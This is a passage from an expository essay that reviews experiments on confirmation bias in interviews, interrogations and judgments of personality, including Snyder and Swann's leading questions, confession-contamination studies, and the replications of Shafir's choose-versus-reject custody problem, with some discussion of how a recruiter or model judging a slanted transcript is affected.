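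Suppose a second interviewer wants to know whether the same woman is an introvert, and asks "Do you enjoy quiet evenings alone?" The rates are reversed, so 95% of introverts and 80% of extraverts say yes. If people of the same type answer the two questions independently, 76% of each type will say yes to both, so the two answers together don't help show which type she is. But one interviewer will think she is probably an extravert and the other will think she is probably an introvert, even though both questions were reasonable and the answers sounded honest.

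*Hypothesis Confirmation* (Zuckerman, 1995) tested whether this happens in real conversations. Some participants questioned others about their personality traits and then drew conclusions from the answers. Neither group knew the purpose of the study. The questioners mostly asked questions for which a yes would support their hypothesis, and the people answering said yes more often than no. As a result, the answers tended to support whichever trait the questioner was testing for, and the questioners concluded that the person had it.

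Better questions may not solve this problem, since Zuckerman found that more diagnostic data led to a greater confirmation bias. A possible reason is that an insincere yes misleads the interviewer more when a yes would normally be more telling. In the invented figures, 90% of extraverts and 20% of introverts would say yes to the question about talking to strangers. If half of the noes again turn into yeses, the rates become 95% and 60%. An interviewer who doesn't know about the change will be 82% sure that a person who says yes is an extravert, when 61% would be right. The error is 21 points, compared with six for the party question.

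A large number of yeses does not prove acquiescence. In the original party example, three quarters of people said yes and everybody was telling the truth. An interviewer who expects that many yeses won't be misled by them. The bias arises when interviewers don't allow for how easily the yeses come, and McKenzie says that they apparently don't. McKenzie also notes that the problem is limited to yes-or-no questions in social settings. That is a narrow category in the psychology of reasoning, but it covers much of what happens in job interviews.

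### Treating yes and no alike

People can also reach a wrong conclusion when the answers are honest. *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing* (Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues, 1992) found that people were fairly good at telling useful questions from useless ones, but not at seeing that two answers to the same question can differ greatly in strength as evidence.

Their experiments used a made-up planet with equal numbers of two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos. In one typical problem, 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos have some feature, and the participant wants to know whether a creature is a Glom. If the creature says it lacks the feature, the probability that it is a Glom should rise from 0.50 to 0.64. If it says it has the feature, the probability should fall to 0.17. According to McKenzie, the participants' average answers were 0.62 and 0.27. Participants were about right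 when the creature's answer supported their hypothesis, but they didn't lower their confidence nearly enough when it went against the hypothesis.

This gives the favored hypothesis a small edge. Since 70% of the creatures would give the supporting answer, the participants' average confidence would be 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.515, when it should be 0.50. The error after the rarer answer is large, but only 30% of the creatures would give that answer.

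Slowiaczek and colleagues suspected that people were judging the strength of an answer by how far apart the two groups are. That gap is a good way to judge a question, but it is the same for both answers. In the party example, extraverts and introverts are 30 points apart on yes (90% against 60%) and also on no (10% against 40%). An interviewer who went by the gap might move 15 points in either direction. That is the correct average size of the move, but it is too much after a yes and only half of what it should be after a no. Average confidence that people are extraverts would then be 57.5%, even without acquiescence.

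Rusconi and McKenzie (2013), in *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing*, noticed that this explanation doesn't fully fit the data. In all of these problems the two groups were 40 points apart, and the stronger answer should have left people 19 points more certain than the weaker one. Participants saw a difference of 11 points when the stronger answer was yes, but only two to four points when it was no. No is the stronger answer to the party question, so people are likely to do worst on questions of this kind.

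This may be because people generally pay more attention to what is present than to what is absent. McKenzie lists this as another habit that can combine with positive questions to produce a bias, because a yes both supports the hypothesis and gets the most attention.

Rusconi and McKenzie gave similar problems to 110 students in San Diego, but included questions whose two answers were equally strong evidence. The students again underrated differences in strength between the answers, especially when "no" was the stronger one, but they also saw differences where there were none. So the mistake is more general than a tendency to treat "yes" and "no" alike. In a second experiment, participants who also saw the percentage of each group without the feature judged the strength of the answers more accurately.

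All of the evidence above comes from experiments about imaginary creatures. In a 2006 study, McKenzie found that people paid more attention to the difference between answers when the problems concerned the heights of men and women. Extraverts and introverts are surely more familiar than Gloms, so the planet experiments probably overstate how badly an interviewer would do. However, interviewers might do worse than this suggests because, unlike the participants in those experiments, they aren't given the percentages.

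### One telling yes and several weak noes

Some questions, such as "Have you ever been in prison?" in a test for dishonesty, have one answer that is rare and very informative. A yes is strong evidence of dishonesty, but a no is only weak evidence of honesty, because most dishonest people have never been to prison. Psychologists call such questions asymmetric. In a symmetric question, yes and no are equally strong evidence. Rusconi and colleagues class "Do you like parties?" as symmetric, which would be right if, say, 80% of extraverts and 20% of introverts said yes, instead of the 90% and 60% invented above.

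Earlier researchers had argued that asymmetric questions protect stereotypes. Someone who suspects immigrants of dishonesty risks little by asking whether they have been in prison, because a yes would seem to confirm the suspicion and a no would barely weaken it. Sacchi, Rusconi and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of asymmetric questions on impression formation*, tested what happens when people have no strong expectation. In that case, strong answers are bound to be rare, so the interviewer will mostly hear weak ones.

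Researchers asked 97 students in Milan to estimate how likely it was that one anonymous man was creative and another was cheerful, before and after reading each man's answers to five questions. One group read answers to symmetric questions, three yes and two no. Another group read answers to asymmetric questions, which were slanted toward confirming the trait, such as "Have you ever patented an invention?" These answers were one yes, which was strong evidence for the trait, and four noes, which were weak evidence against it. The researchers had used other students' ratings to balance the two sets, so that both should have supported the trait equally. Estimates rose by about seven points after the symmetric set but fell by about ten after the asymmetric set.

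The size of this reversal depended on the trait. The asymmetric set lowered the estimate by 25 points for cheerfulness, but raised it by about four for creativity, compared with 17 for the symmetric set. When the evidence was supposed to count against the trait, the difference between the two kinds of question was smaller and only marginally significant. Sacchi and colleagues suspect that the wording weakened the effect, because many of those questions contained awkward negatives such as "Don't you ever like joking?"

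The researchers also balanced the evidence incorrectly. They added up how far each answer on its own would move the estimate, when they should have multiplied the likelihood ratios. Multiplying would usually give the one strong yes even more weight, which makes the students' error look worse, unless some answers overlap in what they reveal about the man.

A second study avoids most of this difficulty. Sixty students read the answers that ten members of an unnamed group gave to a single question, then judged how common the trait was in the group. Each answer came from a different person, so averaging them makes sense. On a seven-point scale, students who read nine weak yeses and one no rated the group 4.90. Those who read two strong yeses and eight weak noes rated it 3.18, although the total evidence was again supposed to be equal. In both studies, people seem to have relied more on the number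 of yes and no answers than on how strong each answer was as evidence.

Slanted questions can produce evidence against the hypothesis they were meant to support. An interviewer might try to show that the museum applicant is outgoing by asking whether she has ever acted on stage, given a speech at a wedding or started a club. Like nearly everyone, she would probably say no to most of these, and so she would seem shy. The result might be different if the interviewer already had a strong belief about her. For instance, firefighters can often say yes when asked whether they have risked their lives for someone, so the informative answer is also common among them.

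The students in Rusconi and colleagues' study expected supporting answers more often from symmetric questions. They also estimated how likely supporting answers were, and the researchers compared these estimates with a baseline calculated from other people's judgments. The students overestimated the chance of a supporting answer to symmetric questions, but their estimates for both kinds of asymmetric questions were close to the baseline on average.

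When the students seemed to expect support for a trait, they may often have simply expected to hear yes. If a yes to a symmetric question would support the trait, they expected support 98% of the time for pleasant traits such as honesty and every time for unpleasant ones such as rigidity. If a no would support it, they expected support only 52% of the time for pleasant traits and 34% for unpleasant ones. Rusconi and colleagues suggest that it takes an extra mental step to see that a no can support a hypothesis. The students may also have learned from ordinary conversation that people tend to say yes. If so, they knew enough to give a yes less weight, but they received no answers in this experiment, so they had no chance to do this.

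## Do readers and listeners correct for an interviewer's leading questions?

People who judge someone from a slanted interview often have the questions as well as the answers, so a careful judge could correct for the slant. In most experiments on this, people corrected for it very little.

### The same women on two tapes

The 12 listeners in Snyder and Swann's second study could not correct for the interviewers' questions, because they heard only the target's side of each interview, three answers from the beginning and three from the end. They also knew nothing about the hypothesis. They rated each of the 40 targets on ten six-point scales. They rated women whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than women whose interviewers were testing for introversion. The differences for "outgoing" and "enthusiastic" were borderline, and those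 for "sociable", "warm", "friendly" and "talkative" were too small to be reliable. When Snyder and Swann added up all ten scales, the difference was just significant (p = 0.04).

These listeners' ratings differed modestly between the two groups, most clearly on poise. A woman who has to explain what makes it hard for her to open up to people may sound less at ease, whatever she says. Kassin and Gudjonsson, psychologists who study confessions, later made a stronger claim than the ratings support, writing that the listeners inferred that the targets "truly were introverted or extraverted."

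In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982), four women each answered six extravert questions and six introvert questions from the Minnesota list over an intercom. They had to answer without repeating or rephrasing the question, so that the answers alone would not reveal it. The researchers played one part of one woman's interview to each of 121 male students, who heard the questions, the answers or both. Another 34 students heard no tape and knew only a few facts about the woman, such as her hometown, major and height. All the students rated the woman on ten seven-point scales, with higher scores meaning more extraverted.

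| What the listeners heard | After introvert questions | After extravert questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 | 1.21 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 | 1.98 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 | 1.59 |

Students who heard no tape gave an average rating of 4.40.

The same four women were on both kinds of tape, so listeners who fully corrected for the questions should have rated them about the same on each. The ratings differed by 1.98 points among listeners who heard only the answers, and so couldn't correct for the questions, and by 1.59 points among those who heard both. That reduction was too small to distinguish from chance, but with only about 20 listeners in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate correction.

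The ratings from students who heard only the questions are harder to explain. These students didn't know how the woman had answered, yet they still rated her as the kind of person the questions suggested. They also rated the questions as more biased than students who heard both sides did (5.24 against 4.38 on a scale from one to seven), and expected her answers to reflect the questions more than her personality. Listeners who had heard her answers tended to think they reflected her personality more, and saw no more bias in the questions than students who had heard no tape.

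Swann and colleagues suggest that the students took the bias as a clue about the woman. An interviewer who asks a woman how she livens up parties presumably has some reason to think that she does. The more biased a student thought the questions were, the more extreme his rating of the woman tended to be (a correlation of 0.41). This inference follows from the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should only say things they have evidence for. A judge makes the same kind of inference when a manager who has met the candidate asks, "Is she shy?"

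### Questions from a fishbowl

If listeners draw this inference because they think the interviewer knows something, it should disappear when they learn that she doesn't. In a second experiment, with 198 male students and the tapes of one woman, half of the students heard that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl of packets, each with six questions about one trait. The other half heard nothing about where the questions came from.

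Among students who heard only the questions, those who weren't told the fishbowl story rated the woman 3.74 after introvert questions and 5.05 after extravert ones. Those who were told the story rated her 4.12 and 4.10. The students could ignore a question when they knew that it carried no information about the woman.

The story made much less difference to students who heard the woman's answers. Their ratings still differed by about one point between the two tapes, compared with 1.2 points without the story. This was true even of students who also heard the questions and knew that chance had picked them. They seem to have reasoned that she must be outgoing because she really had described all those outgoing things.

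The two experiments together include three comparisons between people who heard only the answers and people who heard the questions as well. The average gap was 1.39 points for answers alone and 1.25 points for both. Hearing the questions therefore removed about a tenth of the slant, which is a weak correction at best and possibly none.

The data support the proposed explanation less well than the main result. Swann and colleagues conclude that most people assume leading questions rest on evidence. But of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl, 59 said the interviewer had known nothing about the woman. Only 29 thought the interviewer had drawn the questions at random, so many must have believed the interviewer chose them deliberately while knowing nothing about the woman. Perhaps people pick up the suggestion in a question without deciding whether the interviewer had grounds for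 it. The second experiment also relied on a single woman, who may have been unusually obliging in her answers.

### Why the answers are so convincing

People usually accept the premise of a leading question. Swann and colleagues went back to the 40 interviews from Minnesota and found that the targets accepted the premise 97% of the time. About half of the time, the interviewer was asking about a trait that the target did not have, but this made little difference. Most people have been lively on some occasions and shy on others, so they can find an example of either.

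This makes the answers weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of extraverts and 95% of introverts go along when an interviewer asks how they liven up parties. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04. If a woman goes along with six such questions, and the answers are independent among people of the same type, the probability that she is an extravert rises from 0.50 to only 0.56. Swann once heard a very introverted man refuse this question by saying he had never been to a party in his life. In the invented figures, introverts are five times as likely as extraverts to refuse, so one refusal would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.17.

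Listeners can learn more from what someone says in an answer than from the fact that they answered. For example, an extravert may have a better party story than an introvert. To use this difference, a listener has to compare the story with what an ordinary person would have said to the same question. Students who had heard one woman answer six questions had little to compare her answers with.

Asking the target to describe herself may not help either, at least not straight away. Swann and colleagues report an experiment by Swann and Hill in which people answered ten questions meant to elicit evidence of extraversion or ten meant to elicit evidence of introversion. In questionnaires afterward, they described themselves as having more of the trait they had just been talking about. The effect disappeared within several days. If an employer gives a personality questionnaire on the same afternoon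 as a slanted interview, the two results could therefore agree because the interview questions influenced both.

### The questioner's advantage

The best-known example of people overlooking the advantage of choosing the questions is a quiz-game experiment that the psychologists Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz published in 1977. In each pair of students, one was randomly assigned to make up difficult general-knowledge questions and the other to answer them. The questioners could stick to subjects they knew, so the game repeatedly exposed gaps in the contestants' knowledge but not in their own. Contestants and onlookers judged the questioners to be more knowledgeable, even though they knew the roles had been assigned at random.

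The quiz effect has been replicated, but its explanation is disputed. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) reproduced it in Australia and proposed that contestants may praise the questioner because people are expected to be modest about themselves. This norm could also explain why questioners don't claim to be cleverer than the contestants. It is a less convincing explanation for onlookers, who have no reason to be modest on a contestant's behalf.

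A job interviewer decides which parts of the applicant's life come up, even though the interview is usually not a contest like the quiz. The museum applicant can be good company for half an hour because nobody asks about the phone calls she puts off. A reader has to consider the questions that nobody asked, just as the onlookers at the quiz had to.

### Suspects who sound guilty

In mock police interviews, suspects face pressure as well as slanted questions. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003), 52 students either stole $100 in a staged theft or did something similar but innocent. Another 52 students questioned them over headphones, believing either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent. Interviewers who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it and pushed harder for a confession.

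Another 78 students listened to four of the recordings, one for each combination of what the interrogator expected and what the suspect had done. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect, and some both. They knew nothing about the interrogators' instructions. Listeners found suspects more defensive when the interrogator had expected guilt. *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* describes the effect on judgments of guilt more cautiously, reporting that these suspects seemed "somewhat more guilty."

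Kassin and Gudjonsson point out that listeners found the innocent suspects' denials more plausible than the guilty suspects' denials. But the interrogators who expected guilt put the most pressure on innocent suspects, apparently because they took a good denial as resistance. Anyone who reads harsh questioning as a sign that the police must know something would be making the same mistake the students made about the party questions.

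Hill, Memon and McGeorge (2008), in *Role of Confirmation Bias in Suspect Interviews*, tested the effect of the questions more directly. They accused 45 students, some guilty and some innocent, of cheating on a task, and asked them either neutral questions or questions that presumed guilt. The type of question had no detectable effect on whether the students confessed. But 58 other students listened to some of the recordings, and Portnoy, Hope and colleagues report in *I think you did it!* that these listeners rated the suspects who were asked questions that presumed guilt as more nervous, more defensive and guiltier. Among these suspects, the listeners rated the innocent ones as guiltier than the guilty ones. With so few suspects, a few nervous speakers could have produced this reversal, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

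Portnoy and colleagues found no similar effect on what suspects say. They had 90 people do office tasks in a room with a wallet in it, then accused them of stealing the wallet. An interviewer acted as if she thought they were guilty, acted as if she thought they were innocent, or stayed neutral. Participants noticed the difference, but their alibis were about equally detailed and accurate in all three groups. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored no effect by about four to one for the number of correct details and about eight to one for accuracy.

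This result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the interviewer asked no leading questions and nobody rated how guilty the suspects seemed. She told each person what she believed, then stayed silent while they gave a single statement. The experiment suggests that an interviewer's suspicion does not by itself damage the factual content of an innocent person's account, though a sample of 90 could have missed a small effect.

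If suspects seem guilty because their voices sound nervous, people who read a transcript may be affected less than people who listen. But the women in Texas said different things depending on the questions, and a transcript would preserve that difference.

### When hearing the interview helps

Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020), in *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?*, found the clearest evidence that listeners can correct for an interviewer's influence. In a first experiment, students acting as investigators inspected the scene of a staged theft and then questioned suspects by phone. The suspects had to deny everything, but afterward a research assistant told all of them, including the innocent ones, to give a detailed confession. The innocent suspects' confessions contained an average of nearly two of the nine details that only the thief and the investigators should have known.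 The suspects had learned these details from the investigators' questions, such as one about which side of the room the briefcase was on. The investigators often didn't realize that they had given anything away.

The researchers then played the recordings to 499 people online. Some heard only a confession, and others heard the interview first. They estimated how likely it was that the suspect had committed the theft.

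| Suspect | Confession only | Interview and confession |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 85% | 89% |
| Innocent | 84% | 74% |

In Alceste and colleagues' experiment, people who heard only the confession could hardly tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Those who also heard the interview rated innocent suspects ten points less likely to be guilty, while the small rise for guilty suspects was not significant. The correction was incomplete, since these listeners still rated innocent suspects 74% likely to be guilty on average. The researchers preregistered their predictions and used a much larger sample than the older experiments had.

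Listeners may have noticed when the investigator mentioned a detail before the suspect did. Alceste and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people were less likely to judge a confessor guilty when the interrogator had mentioned the details first. The innocent suspects' denials in the interview may also have sounded more sincere, and listeners who heard only the confession never heard those denials.

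Leading questions about personality are harder to correct for. A listener can catch an interrogator mentioning the briefcase, because the detail can be traced to who said it and when. When the museum applicant talks about her quiz night, everything she says is true and comes from her, so a reader of the transcript has no such detail to catch. The transcript also lacks the information that would change the reader's judgment of her.

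The listeners in these experiments were students or online workers, but professionals may not do better. Kassin and Gudjonsson describe related experiments on lie detection, in which people judged whether suspects in short recorded interviews were telling the truth. Untrained students were right 56% of the time, students trained in a popular police method 46%, and police investigators 50%. The investigators were the most confident. Spotting lies is a different task from allowing for leading questions, but experience doesn't guarantee good judgment of recorded interviews.

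Readers who already suspect the person being questioned may also be less likely to notice problems with the questions. In *The Effect of Guilt Presumptions on the Perception of Suspect Interrogations*, 141 people read about a suspected homicide and then read the transcript of an interrogation. Those led to presume guilt judged the interrogator's conduct more favorably and tended to overlook confrontational methods. Even so, they were less convinced of the suspect's guilt after reading the transcript than before.

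### Judging from a slanted transcript

A recruiter or a model with a full transcript is in the same position as the students who heard both the questions and the answers. The experiments suggest what any judge would need to correct for leading questions, but they tested only people, so we can't tell from them whether a model would correct more or less than people do.

The judge needs to know where the questions came from. If the interviewer chose them after talking to the applicant's former boss, the questions themselves may be informative about the applicant, unlike questions from a printed form. But the judge is then partly relying on the boss's opinion, so an employer who counts the boss's view and the judge's verdict as two separate opinions is counting some of the same evidence twice.

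The judge also needs to see the questions. Removing them did not protect the listeners in Texas, since those who heard only the answers were influenced at least as much, on average, as those who heard both the questions and the answers. In the confession experiment, people without the interview could barely tell innocent suspects from guilty ones. A model given only a summary of the applicant's answers loses its best chance of detecting that every question was about parties.

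A judge who notices that the questions were leading still can't recover the answers to questions that nobody asked, so the judge should mainly become less certain. A judge who would give an applicant nine out of ten for being outgoing should move toward a typical applicant's score, or say that the interview doesn't provide enough evidence for a score, though many scoring forms don't have that option.

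Asking more judges won't correct for leading questions, because they all read the same slanted transcript. An employer could detect the slant by interviewing the applicant again with questions that lean the other way, as Swann and colleagues did with four women, and checking whether the judgment changes.

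## Does the question put to the reader change the verdict on the same person?

Once an interview is over, the wording of a question can change only how a reader uses the answers or reports a conclusion.

Researchers can easily test a model judge for such an effect by rewording the prompt and keeping the transcript the same. In the best-known experiments on people, by contrast, participants read about someone, gave the text back, and answered the question from memory two days later.

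### A week in Jane's life

Snyder and Cantor (1979), in *Testing hypotheses about other people*, gave participants a long account of one week in the life of a woman named Jane, who was outgoing in some scenes and shy in others. Two days later, they asked some participants how well Jane would suit a job selling real estate, which seems to call for an extravert, and asked others about a job as a research librarian, which seems to call for an introvert. Before rating her, participants wrote down the facts they remembered and considered relevant. Both groups listed more facts supporting Jane's fitness for the job they were asked about than facts against it. They also rated her as better suited to that job than to the other.

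The result for the ratings is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups' ratings did not differ in the first experiment, as Blyth (1981) points out in *The evidence and mechanisms employed in intuitive hypothesis testing*. The preference for the named job appeared only in the second experiment, where participants rated Jane for that job and then for the other one. Someone who has just explained why Jane might make a good librarian is unlikely to then rate her higher for selling houses. Blyth also gives average ratings of 3.86 for the librarian job and 3.88 for the sales job on a scale from one to six, so participants were lukewarm about Jane for either job.

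Burchell raises a different objection, that participants learned something real about Jane when they heard that she had applied for the job or that the employer had accepted her. People who apply to sell houses are probably more outgoing than people who apply to work in a research library, so a participant who rated Jane a little higher for the job she had applied for may have been reasoning well.

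In a third experiment, Snyder and Cantor let participants decide how to test whether someone suited a job. The participants mostly planned to look for qualities that would count in the person's favor. This suggests that people hear "Is she suited to this?" as a request for reasons she might be. If so, the favorable facts they list reflect how they understood the task and may be weak evidence of what they believe.

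### What people remembered and what they made of it

Blyth repeated the Jane experiment with 135 students at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether the question affects what people remember or how they interpret it. The account of Jane's week contained 11 facts that suggested an introvert, 9 that suggested an extravert, and 10 that were intended to suggest neither.

Two days later, 30 students listed the facts they considered relevant to one of the jobs, as in the original experiment. Another 90 listed everything they could remember about Jane, then scored each fact from −3 to +3 for what it implied about one job. The other 15 did the same for both jobs. All the students then rated Jane's suitability from 1 to 6.

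| What the students did first | Librarian | Real-estate sales |
|---|---|---|
| Listed everything, considered both jobs | 3.33 | 2.87 |
| Listed everything, considered one job | 3.44 | 2.49 |
| Listed relevant facts, considered one job | 3.93 | 2.47 |

The ratings don't show that considering only one job made Jane seem better suited to it. That effect would make both columns higher in the lower rows than in the top row. The librarian ratings are higher there, but the sales ratings are lower, and none of these differences was reliable. Students who considered a single job thought Jane would make a better librarian than saleswoman. The groups were small, though, with only about 15 students behind each figure in the bottom row, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

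Blyth told some of the students that Jane's friends thought she might be good at the job, and others that her friends thought she might not be. This didn't change the ratings either, which is surprising, because the opinion of people who know her is evidence of how well she would do.

The facts students remembered varied a little with the question. Students asked to list relevant facts named more supporting than opposing ones for both jobs (28% versus 21% of their facts for the librarian job, and 22% versus 18% for the sales job). Students asked to list everything remembered more introvert facts whichever job they were considering. Blyth concludes, plausibly, that asking people to recall everything first suppresses the slant toward supporting facts, although the two instructions did not produce significantly different lists.

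Blyth found that students interpreted 43% of the facts they recalled and scored more favorably than the original classification had, and only 10% less favorably. Many remembered that Jane drove a small Datsun. One student considering her for a job as a librarian took this as a sign that she was reserved and unflashy. Another, considering her for a sales job, said an economical car would help with so much driving. Jane also planned to read up on the tax questions in a local election, which one student took as a sign of a talent for research and another as a sign of an interest in land values.

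Blyth argues that the question influenced how students read the facts. However, a cheap car might help someone who drives clients around all day, and Blyth concedes that some of the "irrelevant" facts, such as Jane's punctuality, would matter in any job. The students who considered both jobs provide a stronger objection. For the librarian job, they counted 55% of the irrelevant facts in her favor, compared with 52% among students who considered only that job. So having a single job in mind can't explain the generous readings. Students may have looked for ways Jane could suit whatever job they were considering, and they could do that for two jobs as easily as for one.

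### A real acquaintance

Burchell also doubted that reading four pages about an invented woman was equivalent to knowing a real person. He asked 52 Warwick undergraduates to judge the head of their department. A computer randomly assigned each student to decide either how extraverted or how introverted the man was, and displayed a profile of the matching type. The students listed six to twelve facts about him, then all completed the same two measures of his extraversion.

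This design avoids the main problems with the Jane experiment. Nobody suggested to the students that the man was one type or the other, and everyone completed the same final measures, so their answers are directly comparable.

| | Asked how extraverted he was | Asked how introverted he was |
|---|---|---|
| Extravert facts listed | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Introvert facts listed | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Questionnaire score (0 to 24) | 12.4 | 10.1 |
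| Rating scales (−50 to 50) | 14.1 | 7.8 |

Burchell calls this strong evidence, and it shows better than the Jane experiments that a question can shift a verdict on a real person. The shift is small, with the question accounting for 4% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 6% in the ratings. By comparison, real differences between extraverted and introverted targets accounted for 41% and 25% on the same two measures in one of Burchell's interview experiments. Burchell also tested only for a change in the predicted direction. A test for a change in either direction would leave the questionnaire result just short of significance.

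The students knew these men mainly as lecturers, and many said they were guessing. The questionnaire asked whether the man would do almost anything for a dare, and offered no "don't know" option. One student had written that the head of department would rather have a quiet drink with close friends than go to a boisterous party. When Burchell asked why, the student admitted hardly knowing him and said, "I thought that was the sort of thing you wanted." The quiet drink seems to have come from the profile on the screen. Since the profile and the question always changed together, the experiment can't show whether the question alone would have had the same effect.

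Burchell suggests that thinking about extraverts makes it easier to remember outgoing behavior. A recruiter with a transcript relies less on memory and can look up the wedding party as easily as the quiz night. But the recruiter still has to decide what to reread and, like the students, may guess about things the interview didn't cover.

### When the request asks for reasons

Some scoring forms have raters list evidence before they give a score, as in "List any concerns about the candidate, then rate her." Davies (2003), in *Confirmatory Bias in the Evaluation of Personality Descriptions*, tested requests like this in four experiments, although students judged themselves rather than other people.

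In the first, 85 students rated how accurately 13 vague statements described them, on a scale from one to ten. One statement was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Students who first wrote down examples from their own lives that fitted the statements gave an average rating of 7.70, compared with 5.96 for those who wrote down examples that didn't fit. The average was 7.15 for students who wrote both kinds and 7.06 for those who wrote nothing.

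Vague statements like these fit almost anyone, so Davies used test results in the second experiment. A month after 102 students had taken a personality test, half of them rated descriptions based on their real scores and the other half rated descriptions based on their reversed scores. The students rated the true descriptions 1.4 points higher on average than the false ones (6.80 against 5.40). Having students write down supporting rather than contradicting examples made a slightly larger difference, raising ratings by about 1.5 points (6.82 against 5.33).

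The order in which students listed examples also affected their ratings. In the third experiment, the average rating was 7.29 when students listed supporting examples first and 6.19 when they listed contradicting examples first. Students who listed nothing gave an average of 7.10, close to the supporting-first figure. Davies infers that people who get no instructions also begin with supporting examples. In the first three experiments, when students could choose their own order, between 64% and 74% of their first thoughts were supporting ones.

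Davies explains this with output interference, a finding from memory research that recalling some items makes it harder to recall others. Students wrote fewer examples of whichever kind came second. Tiredness could also explain this, so in the last experiment Davies gave students 90 seconds for each kind. The questions in that experiment came from a scale that measures neuroticism, a tendency to worry and be moody. Students who began with reasons to answer yes scored 6.33 out of 12, and those who began with reasons to answer no scored 4.69.

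These effects are larger than Burchell's, but Davies's instructions were much more forceful. A student who has just written down three occasions when she was unfriendly may feel silly calling herself friendly. People also know far more about themselves than any transcript could contain, so they can find examples of almost any trait.

Asking people whether they have a trait can change how they judge themselves. Davies describes experiments by Ziva Kunda and colleagues, published in 1993, in which people answered questions such as "Are you extraverted?" They tended to think of examples that fitted the question, and were more likely to conclude that they had the trait than people who answered the opposite question.

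### Which parent gets the child?

In 1993 Eldar Shafir published an experiment in which people could see the evidence while they answered. Participants imagined serving on a jury that had to give one of two divorced parents sole custody of an only child. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) reprints the descriptions of the parents. Parent A has an average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems and an extremely active social life.

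Some participants chose which parent should get custody of a child, and others chose which parent should be denied it. The two questions are equivalent because denying custody to one parent gives it to the other. Yet 64% of the first group awarded custody to Parent B, while 55% of the second group denied it to Parent B. This means that 45% of the second group gave Parent B custody, 19 percentage points fewer than in the first.

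Shafir attributed this to compatibility, meaning that people look for strengths when they have to choose somebody and weaknesses when they have to reject somebody, because those are the reasons that fit each task. Parent A has few notable strengths or weaknesses, while Parent B has more of both and so receives more than half of the awards and more than half of the denials. Shafir called the option with more strengths and weaknesses "enriched" and the plainer one "impoverished", and reported the same pattern across eight problems, which also involved vacations, lotteries and ice cream.

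The museum applicant is an enriched candidate because she has both a clear strength, her quiz night, and a clear weakness, the phone calls she didn't make. Suppose her rival is pleasant, punctual and unremarkable. If the compatibility hypothesis is right, the museum applicant has a better chance when the manager asks a recruiter whom to hire than when the manager asks whom to drop.

Julie Downs and Shafir extended the idea to personality in 1999, in an experiment that Shafir and Cheek describe. They gave Americans pairs of famous people and asked which one an adjective described better. When the pair was Ronald Reagan and John Major, the former British prime minister, 61% said that Reagan was more confident and 71% said that he was more insecure. If the adjectives were opposites, the two figures should total about 100%, but they total 132%. The Americans knew much more about Reagan, so they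 could more easily think of something about him that fitted either word. The participants were again judging from memory, and "confident" and "insecure" are not perfect opposites, since someone can be bold in public and anxious at home.

### The custody dispute

The first large replications did not reproduce the custody result. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the problem to thousands of people in several countries. They found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study. Shafir replied that they had tried only one of eight problems and had always presented the parents in the same order, and that the descriptions might have changed in meaning since 1993.

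Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, answered the first two objections. They gave all eight problems to 1,026 Americans online and varied the order of the options. The average effect was practically zero (d = −0.01), compared with Shafir's original figure of about 0.3. Here d is the size of a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 counts as small. The effect replicated in two lottery problems, did not appear in four problems, and reversed in two.

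Shafir and Cheek addressed the last objection. They too had failed to reproduce the 1993 result when they ran the original problem in 2021. In 2022 they asked people to rate each parental attribute and found that Parent A, who was meant to be neutral, now looked quite good. Average working hours, for example, had become attractive. Ratings of frequent work travel went from neutral to negative in only five years, between 2017 and 2022. Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the problem, each with one parent whose attributes were mostly close to neutral and one with clear strengths and weaknesses. Both produced the original pattern.

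| Custody problem | Awarded custody to B | Denied custody to B | Wording shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original, 170 people | 64% | 55% | 19 points |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 1,026 people | 54% | 48% | 2 points |
| Shafir and Cheek, first new version, 552 people | 71% | 57% | 28 points |

Shafir and Cheek's second new version, which kept more of the original attributes, gave a shift of 19 points among 564 people.

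In *On the process and value of direct close replications* (2025), the replicators Chandrashekar and Feldman defended repeating studies with the original materials and asked researchers to be fully open about the assumptions behind their tests. They have a point. The 1993 paper gave no ratings of the individual attributes, so nobody can check against published figures whether Parent A has become more attractive since then. If researchers can always blame a failed replication on changing tastes, it is also hard to say what result would count against the theory.

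Still, the new versions are good evidence that the effect exists. Shafir and Cheek preregistered both studies. In the first new version, most people asked to award custody chose the same parent as most people asked to deny it, a result the rival explanations don't easily explain.

In 1997 the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed a rival explanation, accentuation. He argued that people feel a greater need to justify choosing something than rejecting it, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. Asking people to choose rather than reject should therefore help a popular option and hurt an unpopular one. Chandrashekar and colleagues found this pattern in a problem about two election candidates. When asked whom they would vote for, 9% of people picked the candidate with more strengths and more weaknesses. When asked whom they would not vote for, 29% rejected the other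 candidate. In 1993 the difference was reversed, with figures of 21% and 8%.

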